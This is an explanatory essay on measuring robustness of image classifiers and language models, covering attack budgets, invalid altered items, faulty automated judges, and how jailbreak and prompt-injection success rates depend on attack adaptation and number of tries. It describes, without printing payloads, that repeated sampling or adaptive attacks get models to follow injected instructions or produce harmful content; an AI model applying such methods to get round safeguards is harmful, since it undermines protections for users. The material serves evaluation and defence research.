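Tests of AI agents have the same problem. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models against instructions planted in e-mails and other outside data. Many defences that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to the attacks. They also warn against mistaking incompetence for security, because a model that follows instructions badly may also fail to follow the attacker's.

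*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on two small open models, using seven existing defences and AgentDojo tasks. Its attack success rate is the share of all attacked runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. For each defence, the paper takes the highest rate among static attacks and the highest among adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, these highest rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a version of Llama, the average was 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks.

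These figures probably overstate the effect of adapting the attacks. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 because they are resource-intensive. They chose these 40 from cases where a static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. If only 52% of the 420 cases were vulnerable in this way, and static attacks never worked on the others, the same static attacks would succeed on 21.7 / 0.52, or about 42%, of the vulnerable cases, and the selection would account for the whole rise.

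Selection is a less convincing explanation for individual defences. Static attacks had low success rates against some defences that adaptive attacks beat up to 50% of the time, although with 40 cases the margin of error on that figure is about 15 points either way. A cleaner test would run the static attacks on the same 40 cases.

He and colleagues also propose a defence that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. This is much better than the existing defences did, but a different attack might succeed more often.

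### Accuracy at more than one budget

Testers can find, for each item, the smallest change that makes the model fail, instead of repeating an attack at several perturbation budgets. Accuracy at any budget is then the share of items for which that change is larger than the budget.

Suppose a test has five images. The model gets one wrong unaltered, and the smallest changes that fool it on the other four are 2, 6, 9 and 20 brightness steps. Clean accuracy is 80%. Accuracy falls to 60% at a budget of 4 steps, 40% at 8 and 20% at 16, so the gap is 20, 40 or 60 points depending on the budget. A plot of accuracy against budget shows all of these gaps, because the curve starts at clean accuracy and the gap at any budget is how far the curve has fallen.

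Two models can have the same gap at the standard budget but different gaps at smaller and larger budgets. One may lose most of its accuracy to tiny changes and then level off, while the other stays accurate under small changes and then loses accuracy sharply as the changes grow. If the likely attacker can make only very small changes, the second model is the better choice.

Two models' accuracy curves can also cross as the attack budget grows. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models under a cap on the overall size of the change. At the standard budget, AutoAttack left the first with 71.1% accuracy and the second with 58.9%, but the second was more accurate at larger budgets. When the researchers scored each model on its whole curve, the second did slightly better. Across the range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking.

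The measured drop also depends on how testers measure the size of a change. One of the models, trained to withstand small changes to every pixel, kept 66.5% accuracy under a budget that limited the change to each pixel, but 9.1% under a standard budget for the sum of all the changes. A curve drawn for one type of budget is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under another.

A curve of accuracy against attack budget can also reveal a failing attack. A larger budget allows everything a smaller one did, so accuracy should keep falling and eventually reach zero. If the curve levels off well above zero, the attack's search has stopped working. However, a large budget also risks letting the attacker change what the image shows.

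### When the altered item no longer has its original answer

Even a change within the standard budget can alter what an image shows. The test may then count a reasonable answer as an error, which makes the measured gap too large.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how often this happens on CIFAR-10. Their best model correctly classified 93.7% of the 10,000 unaltered test images and 73.7% under AutoAttack, a gap of 20.0 points. Its accuracy under attack was a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, tried to classify the altered versions of the 2,629 images the model got wrong under attack. The three people then classified the originals too.

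On average, the people still gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 altered images, or 64%. GPT-4 did so for 44%. Every person did at least 21% worse on the altered images than on the originals, so the alterations caused at least some of the errors.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. Some of the invalid images were unclear, but in 39% of the 727, most judges chose the same wrong label as the model, usually because the image now seemed to show a different object.

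This limits the accuracy any model can reach on the test. If people got all of the other 7,371 altered images right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, so a model as good as a person would still show an accuracy gap. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from how accuracy grows with model size and training data, and found it would level off at around 90%. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three people who all worked on the project.

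Removing the 727 invalid images raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. The effect on the gap is less certain because testers also have to remove the originals of those images from the clean run, and the result depends on how many of them the model classified correctly. If it classified all 727 correctly, the gap would fall from 20.0 to 13.7 points. The gap would fall less if some were among the roughly 630 images the model got wrong before the attack.

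Invalid images are probably a bigger problem for robust models than for weak ones. An attack can usually fool an undefended model with changes that mean nothing to a person, but to fool a model that ignores such changes, it has to alter features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that people are more easily misled by images made to fool a robust model. As defences improve, a larger part of the remaining gap may come from invalid images in the test.

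Some images have more than one reasonable label even before they are altered. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) showed people the images that a classifier had got wrong and asked whether its label was relevant. Stock and Cisse accepted the label if at least four out of five people agreed, which reduced the error rate from 92.0% to 76.8% on altered images and from 22.7% to 9.5% on ordinary images.

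The gap hardly changes if testers apply the new, more generous labels to both runs. It would fall from 69 points to 67, although the comparison is rough because the attacked images came from only 20 categories. If testers applied the new labels only to the attacked run, the gap would shrink to 54 points.

Rewording a question can also change its right answer, and worst-case scoring makes this problem worse. Suppose 2% of rewordings accidentally do this. With one rewording per question, this adds at most 2 points to the gap. With twenty independent rewordings per question, about a third of the questions will have at least one invalid version (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). A strict worst-case score can count all of those questions as failures, so invalid rewordings can account for a large part of the measured gap.

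### When the judge is wrong

Grading open-ended answers takes judgment, unlike checking whether a classifier answered "cat", and many studies use a language model to do it. Its grading mistakes can make the measured drop too small or too large.

Suppose that a judge accepts a share *s* of the right answers and rejects a share *t* of the wrong ones. If these shares are the same in both runs, then

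measured gap = (*s* + *t* − 1) × true gap.

If a judge is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, a true 30-point gap will appear as 27 points. At 55% accuracy it will appear as 3 points, and at 50% it will disappear.

If the judge's error rates differ between the two runs, it can produce a measured drop even when the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in both runs, but words its answers oddly after the perturbation. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers in both runs, but accepts 95% of right answers in the clean run and only 85% after the perturbation, the measured accuracies are 86% and 77%, a drop of 9 points.

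*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the automated judges that decide whether an attack has made a language model produce harmful content. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels for the replies. Scores ranged from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and replies scoring 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 labelling assignments done by hired workers and agreed with 95% of the decisions.

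They then compared four widely used judges with the human labels on a set containing equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For the same type of attack, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model's replies to 58% on another's. Making the judges stricter or more lenient didn't solve the problem.

These results don't mean that the judges are useless on every reply. The researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had already called harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would recognise. But the flagged replies are the ones that make up a reported success rate. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

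False alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, then 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag, even if every reply is harmless. One attack in the audit made as many as 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, its reported success rate was the highest of all the attacks, but its corrected rate was the lowest.

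The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. If a judge reports that 80% of attacks succeeded and its precision is 30%, the corrected rate is 24%. The precision has to come from the same attack and the same model, because it varied a lot across attacks and models. The correction can only lower the rate, because it doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed. The audit can't show how many there were, because nobody labelled the replies that the first judge passed as safe.

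Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the four judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong on several types of request. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially if they were trained on similar data.

### How to find the fault

A suspiciously small gap suggests a weak attack or a judge that misses failures, while a suspiciously large one suggests invalid items or a judge that wrongly marks answers as failures. A few checks can usually distinguish these causes.

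For attacks on images, Athalye and colleagues list five comparisons whose outcome is known in advance:

| Check | Expected result if the attack works |
|---|---|
| Compare one large step with many small ones | Many small steps cause more errors |
| Compare full access to the model with limited access | Full access causes more errors |
| Remove the limit on the size of the change | Accuracy falls to 0% |
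| Try 100,000 or more random changes to an image that survived the attack | None of them fools the model |
| Raise the perturbation budget | Accuracy keeps falling |

If any of these checks fails, the testers need a better attack before they can report a gap. Passing all five doesn't prove the attack is good, since the list doesn't cover every kind of gradient masking. Removing the limit produces many invalid images, but that doesn't matter here because the aim is to test the search rather than the model.

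To check the items, testers can take a random sample of the altered versions that fooled the model and show them to people who haven't seen the originals. These people should answer without seeing the model's answers, and then answer the original versions too, since an item they get wrong both times was hard or badly labelled to begin with. If 100 randomly chosen items are all valid, the true share of invalid ones is probably below 3%.

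To check the judge, people need to mark a sample of the model's answers without knowing how the judge marked them. The sample should include answers the judge passed and answers it failed, from both runs and every type of attack. If the altered item is valid but the judge's mark differs from the one people gave, the judge's mark is wrong. If people give the original answer to the altered item and also agree that the model got it wrong, the error should count toward the gap.

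## When can the gaps of two models be compared?

An image classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is useless, but its accuracy gap is zero, so ranking models by gap alone would put it first.

Less extreme models have the same problem. A model can only lose answers it originally got right, so its gap can't exceed its clean accuracy. A model that gets 30% of the unaltered items right can lose at most 30 points, while one that gets 95% right can lose up to 95. A small gap may therefore come from resistance to attack or from low clean accuracy.

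### A larger gap can belong to the better model

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two classifiers. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the original test data to 75% on changed data, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. Taori and colleagues call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14. But the second is more accurate by 10 points on the original data and by 1 point on the changed data, so it is the better choice for any mixture of the two, even though its gap is nearly three times as large.

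Clean accuracy is a *confounder* in comparisons of two models' gaps because it differs between the models and also affects the result. Taori and colleagues found that many reported gains in robustness came from models that were simply more accurate on everything.

The same pattern appears in language models. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models questions from six datasets in 24 different forms, with changes such as paraphrases and random added text, but no strong attacks. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer every time. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. The datasets ranged from judging film reviews to graduate-level science, so much of that figure probably reflects differences in task difficulty rather than differences between models. Models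 with similar accuracy could still differ a lot in consistency. On a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

One way to make the gaps comparable is to choose models with similar clean accuracy and count only the items each model got right before the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how attacks on images progress, did this with models whose clean accuracy was between 84% and 92%. This avoids blaming the attack for errors the models already made, but each model is then tested on a different set of items. The weaker model's set may contain only easy items, which could make it look more robust than it is. Testers can avoid this by using only the items that both models got right, though the result then applies only to those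 items.

### Effective and relative robustness

*Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy on changed data beyond what its clean accuracy would predict. To make the prediction, Taori and colleagues tested 78 image classifiers with no special protection on original and changed images, and fitted a curve, β, that gives the typical accuracy on changed images for each level of clean accuracy. If acc₁ is a model's clean accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy on the changed data, the effective robustness of model *f* is

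ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)).

The curve becomes a straight line if both accuracies are expressed as log-odds, ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. The line fitted almost perfectly for a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the ImageNet test.

Suppose that ordinary classifiers with 80% clean accuracy typically score 70% on some changed data, and those with 90% typically score 84%. A model that falls from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of +5 points, and one that falls from 90% to 76% has −8. The second model is still more accurate on both datasets, which can't be seen from effective robustness alone.

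It can also hide a harmful defence. A defence that lowers both accuracies can still raise ρ, because a lower clean accuracy lowers the prediction too. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, *relative robustness*, which compares a defended model *f*′ directly with the undefended model *f* that it came from:

τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*).

Relative robustness shows whether the defence helped on the changed data, but not why it helped. Suppose developers make a model larger, and its clean accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while its accuracy on the changed data rises from 70% to 84%. Then τ is +14 points, but ρ is zero on the curve above. The larger model is more accurate on both kinds of data, but no more resistant than its clean accuracy would suggest.

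Taori and colleagues call a defence useful only if both measures are positive. Such a defence may still make the model less accurate for ordinary users. If it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs from 90% to 86% and raises accuracy on altered inputs from 84% to 85%, τ is +1 and ρ is about +7, but the model makes 4 more errors in every 100 unaltered inputs.

Effective and relative robustness often disagree. In one of Taori and colleagues' tests, a classifier had to label every frame correctly in a group of neighbouring video frames that looked alike to people. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network design, had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than expected given their low clean accuracy, but still got fewer groups right than the ordinary ResNet-50.

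Some papers use "relative robustness" to mean something else. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of programs that find objects in images, uses it for the share of clean accuracy that remains after the change. It describes this ratio as independent of absolute performance and therefore suitable for comparing models, but also reports that the ratio rose linearly with accuracy. Dividing by clean accuracy doesn't remove its influence, and the classifier that always answers "cat" would get a ratio of 100%.

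Effective robustness also depends on which data count as "clean". *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group seemed more robust when the clean test was drawn from the other group's dataset. A model tends to score lower on a clean test unlike its training data, which lowers its predicted accuracy on the changed data and makes its actual accuracy there look high by comparison. The paper fixes this by basing the prediction on two clean tests at once. In a similar comparison, this reduced ImageNet models' average advantage over CIFAR-10 models on one changed dataset from 3.9 points to 0.6.

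Researchers designed these measures mainly for natural shifts, which are changes nobody engineered, such as photographs from a new source. Resistance to attacks predicted little about performance under most of those shifts. The formulas also work for attacks, but the correction for clean accuracy may have no effect. If a strong attack reduces every undefended model to 0%, the predicted accuracy is 0% at any clean accuracy, and effective robustness equals accuracy under attack.

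### The gap and the cost of a defence

The accuracy gap is easy to confuse with the drop in clean accuracy caused by a defence. The gap compares one model's results with and without an attack, whereas the drop compares the clean accuracy of a defended model with that of an undefended one. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network had a gap of 41.5 points, and its clean accuracy was 7.9 points below that of their undefended network. The drop affects users every day, while the gap matters only when someone attacks the model.

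Papers on defences usually report the gap, or the figures needed to calculate it, but leave out how much the defence lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026) calculated this drop in *VanillaBench* for 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of models tested with AutoAttack. Bunzel calls the drop the "accuracy gap", but it is different from the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy. The models fall into four settings, each with its own dataset and perturbation budget.

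The accuracy a model loses by being defended depends on which undefended model is the reference. Bunzel used the best undefended model on a public leaderboard, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best one available by the year each defended model appeared. Bunzel also compared each defended model with an undefended one that had the same or a similar architecture (network design). The table gives the average results in percentage points, with the number of exact architecture matches in brackets.

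| Setting | Defended models | Accuracy gap | Cost against the best | Cost against the median | Cost against same or similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 98 | 34.1 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, limit on each pixel | 38 | 34.5 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
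| ImageNet, limit on each pixel | 30 | 26.4 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10, with 100 categories. When attacks could change each pixel only by a limited amount, the average gap was almost the same on both datasets. But the clean accuracy lost by training for robustness was roughly twice as large or more on CIFAR-100, whichever reference is used, so the gap is a poor guide to that loss.

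The right reference model depends on the question. A company that could deploy any model loses the full difference in clean accuracy between its model and the best one, though part of that difference comes from using an older or smaller network. To isolate the effect of the defence, we have to compare models with the same architecture. The year of publication made almost no difference, because the best undefended models appeared early and remained the best.

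The main weakness is the architecture matches. Bunzel matched 184 of the models to an undefended network, but 94 of those matches are approximate because nobody had published an undefended result for the exact design. At least one match seems to be wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 model scored 75.13% on unaltered images, and Bunzel puts this 20.21 points below its approximate match, which implies that the match scored 95.34%. Bunzel gives exactly the same score for the matching network on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset. A related undefended network scored only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the drop in accuracy about 6 points instead of 20. The exact matches are safer, but there are only ten for CIFAR-100.

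These averages also include many old models, and the newest model dates from 2024. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on how much an attack can change each pixel, the ten most robust models averaged 93.7% clean accuracy. That is about 6 points below the best undefended model, while the whole group averaged 12 points below it.

### Attack success rates and the medical-trial analogy

Tests of language models often report an attack success rate instead of clean and adversarial accuracy. Many of these tests use *jailbreaks*, attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often compare success rates that mean different things.

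Comparing the gaps of two models is like comparing survival rates in a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive and 40% on the standard treatment do. This is good evidence for the new treatment if both figures are three-year survival rates. If the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three, the comparison is very weak evidence, because more patients are alive after two years than after three under any treatment. A larger trial would measure both rates more precisely, but they would still not be comparable.

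Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates can be compared if it makes sense to compare the quantities the rates estimate (*conceptual coherence*) and if the rates are accurate measurements of those quantities (*measurement validity*).

Comparisons often fail the first condition because the attacks get different numbers of attempts. In one published comparison, a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the rival method collected only one. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

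Generation Exploitation changes the settings that control how a model picks its words, so Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the attack succeeded because of the settings or the extra attempts. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023, 100 harmful requests and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The share of individual responses that the judge counted as successful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, where the output is most random. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

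These results are compatible because the same average success rate can come from very different distributions of success across requests. If two requests out of ten always succeed and the others never do, the success rate is 20% after both one attempt and 49. If all ten requests have a 20% chance each time, the rate is also 20% after one attempt, but almost 100% after 49. Raising the temperature gave more requests a nonzero chance of success, so more of them succeeded over repeated attempts.

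Repeating a request can work about as well as a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to the 7B version of the model 50 times each, without a jailbreak and at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a new attack should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

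Even when the attack attempts match, errors in judging the answers can distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give harmful answers to 50% of requests. An automated judge is 80% accurate on each system's answers, but it reports attack success rates of 46% and 60%, which makes the first system look much safer. This could happen if the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second.

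The requests may also be a poor measure of harm. The same 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which poses little danger. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests about political activities would, if answered, clearly break the usage policy it was meant to test.

The second condition is stricter than necessary for ranking two models, but not for measuring how large the difference between them is. If a judge makes each kind of error at the same rate on both models, and flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, the measured difference is too small but the order is right.

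### Two models, different numbers of tries

A simple calculation shows how much the number of tries can matter. Suppose that, on any item the model would otherwise get right, each try has a 2% chance of making model A fail and a 1% chance of making model B fail. If the tries are independent, the share of those items on which at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance per try.

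| Tries per item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

Model B is safer than model A in every row. But if one team tests A with 10 tries and another tests B with 100, the published attack success rates are 18% and 63%, which makes B look far worse. If both models have 90% clean accuracy, their accuracy gaps are 16 and 57 points. This comparison fails Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, because testing more items would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

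Even when two models are tested with the same number of tries, which one looks worse can depend on that number. Suppose that model C always fails on 20% of the items and never on the rest, while model D has a 5% chance of failing on any item on each try. After one try, C's failure rate is 20% and D's is 5%, but after ten tries C's is still 20% and D's is about 40%. Testers need to choose a number of tries that a real attacker could make, or report how the failure rate changes with the number of tries. They usually can't convert a published rate from one number of tries to another, because that requires the results for each item, not just the average.

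*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of tries can change the result for a single model. Llama 2-7B gave no harmful answers to 50 unmodified requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 100 times at the same temperature, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. A reader who didn't know the number of tries could easily think the two results came from different models.

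In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of tries for two attacks on one model. The success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewords the request fell from 64% to 16%, while the success rate of an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story rose from 32% to 66%. The new arrangement also gave the rewording attack fewer starting points, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

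More testing can also lower an attack's success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule for repeated evaluations that removes attacks that passed once by luck, and the rate can fall sharply as the number of evaluations rises from one to ten. Two papers could therefore repeat the same test equally often, and repetition could raise the rate in one and lower it in the other if they count successes differently.

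Real tries are also not independent in the way the formula assumes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, points out that near-identical prompts, fresh random variants and attacks that learn from earlier failures produce different curves of success against number of tries. The curve therefore depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model.

It helps to report both the share of individual attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios, so either rate alone would be misleading.

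### When a ranking by gap is justified

Testers can tell which of two models loses more accuracy under attack only if they use the same items, scoring rule, perturbation budget and number of tries for both, and give the attacker equal knowledge of each. If one model loses 10 points on easy questions and another loses 10 points on hard questions, they are not necessarily equally robust.

The attacks don't have to be identical. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that using the same procedure is not always necessary for a valid comparison, and is not enough to ensure one. A test for toxic speech in Canada, for example, needs different versions in English and French. An identical static attack may fail against a model that masks its gradients but work against one that doesn't. It is fairer to adapt the attack to each model, putting similar effort into each, and to check the judge separately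 on each model's answers.

The difference between the gaps also has to be larger than the sampling error. For two models whose results resemble cases A and B in the earlier four-cell table, the gaps have standard errors of about 0.8 and 1.4 points. If the models' flips are unrelated, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a difference below 3 points could easily be chance. Testers who have both models' results on each item can calculate the standard error of the difference more precisely.

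Finally, the models should have nearly equal clean accuracy, so that the one with the smaller gap is also more accurate under attack. If one model is clearly ahead on both accuracies, it is the better choice whatever its gap. If one is ahead on clean items and the other under attack, the right choice depends on how often attacks occur. The model that does better under attack always has the smaller gap, so ranking by gap would favour it even where attacks are rare.

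Two of the best defended CIFAR-10 models come close to meeting these conditions. Bartoldson and colleagues' model, with 93.7% clean accuracy, had a gap of 20.0 points. VanillaBench's most robust CIFAR-10 model against attacks that limit the change to each pixel scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under attack, a gap of 18.3 points. The test images, budget and attack suite were the same, and the clean accuracies are almost equal, so ranking the models by gap is reasonable. But the difference under attack is about 160 of the 10,000 images, far fewer than the 727 that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, so the order could change if testers removed the invalid images for both models.

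## Does the gap predict errors in ordinary use?

Everyday photographs differ from test images in unplanned ways, such as a new camera, poor light, or an object lying on a kitchen floor instead of a shop shelf. It seems reasonable to expect that a classifier fooled by tiny deliberate changes will also struggle with these unplanned ones, and that a classifier with a small accuracy gap will struggle less. If so, the gap would be useful even to people who will never face an attacker.

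Researchers can check whether the gap predicts ordinary errors by testing many models both under attack and on photographs from a new source. For image classifiers, resistance to attack is a poor guide to most of these errors, though there are exceptions.

### What 204 image classifiers showed

In 2020, Taori and colleagues ran the main early check, testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, for about a billion predictions in total. They distinguished *synthetic* shifts, which alter existing images with noise, blur, simulated fog or an attack, for example, from *natural* shifts, which use only unmodified photographs collected in a different way. ImageNetV2, for instance, reproduces the ImageNet test with new photographs, and ObjectNet shows household objects in varied scenes. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so harder images don't explain why classifiers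 score lower on ImageNetV2.

The researchers then compared effective robustness by checking whether classifiers that did better on synthetic shifts than their clean accuracy predicted also did so on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05 for attacks and 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Even the 0.24 correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

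The attacks were fairly mild. Those that capped the change to each pixel allowed at most 2 brightness steps, half the usual limit for ImageNet, so stronger attacks might have ranked the models somewhat differently.

Clean accuracy was a much better predictor. On the log-odds scale, it explained almost all of the variation in undefended classifiers' accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. A strong attack reduces the accuracy of most undefended classifiers to about 0%, so their gaps roughly equal their clean accuracy. Among these classifiers, the one with the largest gap will therefore usually make the fewest mistakes on new photographs.

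Averaging many synthetic tests might hide a few useful ones, so Taori and colleagues also looked at them separately. Tests using brightness changes and some kinds of blur predicted how well models handled natural shifts better than most, but no single test did so consistently. Training on brightness changes or blur also didn't make models much more robust to new photographs than their clean accuracy would suggest.

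The main exception was the test on neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models were more accurate than their clean accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, because the changes between frames are small and models are scored on the worst frame, much as in an attack. Even so, the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 made more mistakes than the ordinary version on both sets, though the difference on the second was only 0.7 points.

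Adversarial training did help in absolute terms on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model beat its predicted accuracy by 22.7 points and its undefended counterpart by 5.7, possibly because such models rely less on fine texture, which a sculpture doesn't share with the real object. Whether a defence against attacks helps in ordinary use therefore depends on how the inputs differ from the training images.

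Training on far more data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One model trained on 300 million images gained nothing beyond what its clean accuracy predicted.

### Why RobustBench seems to disagree

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the public ranking of defended models, reported an apparently opposite result. Defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with higher accuracy under attack were also more accurate on all three changed versions of the data: corrupted images, a newly collected test set, and images from a different source.

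The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Croce and colleagues compared accuracies directly and noted that improvements under attack often came with higher clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of clean accuracy. Some invented figures show how much this matters:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy gap | Accuracy on new photographs |
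|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, defended | 84% | 50% | 34 points | 74% |
| B, defended | 88% | 58% | 30 points | 78% |
| C, defended | 92% | 66% | 26 points | 82% |
| D, undefended | 95% | 0% | 95 points | 85% |

Among the three defended models, A, B and C, those with higher accuracy under attack also have higher accuracy on new photographs and a smaller gap. All four models lose exactly 10 points on new photographs, so resistance to attack makes no difference to the loss. Model D has by far the largest gap and is the most accurate on new photographs. Results from A, B and C alone would suggest that a small gap predicts good performance in ordinary use, but adding D would reverse that conclusion.

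Clean accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the RobustBench results. Defended models tended to do significantly better on corrupted images than undefended ones, especially if their training had limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. But corruptions like noise are also synthetic changes to individual pixels, so this is weak evidence about how models handle new cameras or unfamiliar scenes.

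In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticised the RobustBench comparison for covering only three shifts and 39 CIFAR-10 models from two related families of networks. They tested 706 defended models on many more shifts and found that accuracy under attack on the original data strongly predicted accuracy under attack on the shifted data. This helps anyone who expects attacks on new kinds of images, but it doesn't show that a small gap predicts fewer errors in ordinary use.

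*OODRobustBench* also gives a reason to distrust the size of a gap measured in a laboratory. When the images came from a different source or had been corrupted, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 models with a limit on the attack's change to each pixel, 31% for CIFAR-10 models with a limit on its total change, and 24% for ImageNet models. A defended model may therefore withstand fewer attacks in use than in the test, even if the attacks are no stronger.

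### How a defence can increase reliance on backgrounds

A classifier can learn to recognise a gull partly from the sea behind it. This helps when the gull is over the sea but causes mistakes when it is in a car park. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that training a model to withstand attacks can make it rely more on such misleading cues.

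Suppose that a model adds up two pieces of evidence, one from the bird and one from the background, and gives them weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. An attacker who may make a total change of size ε, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, can shift the result by at most

ε × √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²).

If the model relies only on the bird, with weights of 1 and 0, the attacker can shift the result by ε. If it gives the bird and the background a weight of ½ each, the attacker can shift the result by only about 0.71ε. As long as the bird and the background agree, the model gives roughly the same answers either way, but using both makes it harder to attack, so adversarial training favors giving some weight to the background, in this case the sea.

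If the limit applies to each change separately, the attacker can shift both pieces of evidence by the full ε, so the largest shift is ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|), which is ε with either set of weights. Spreading the weight no longer helps unless the background signal is larger. If its values are three times as large, the model needs only a third of the weight to get the same evidence from it, so the attacker can shift the result by only ε/3.

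Moayeri and colleagues proved a general version of this for a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of normally distributed features. If σ is the typical size of the model's ordinary prediction error, its average squared error under the worst permitted attack is

(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖*w*‖)².

Here ‖*w*‖ is the size of the weights, which is √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) or |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| in the two cases above. Without an attack, ε is zero and the formula reduces to σ². As ε grows, training favors a small ‖*w*‖ more strongly, even if the model has to use misleading cues to achieve it.

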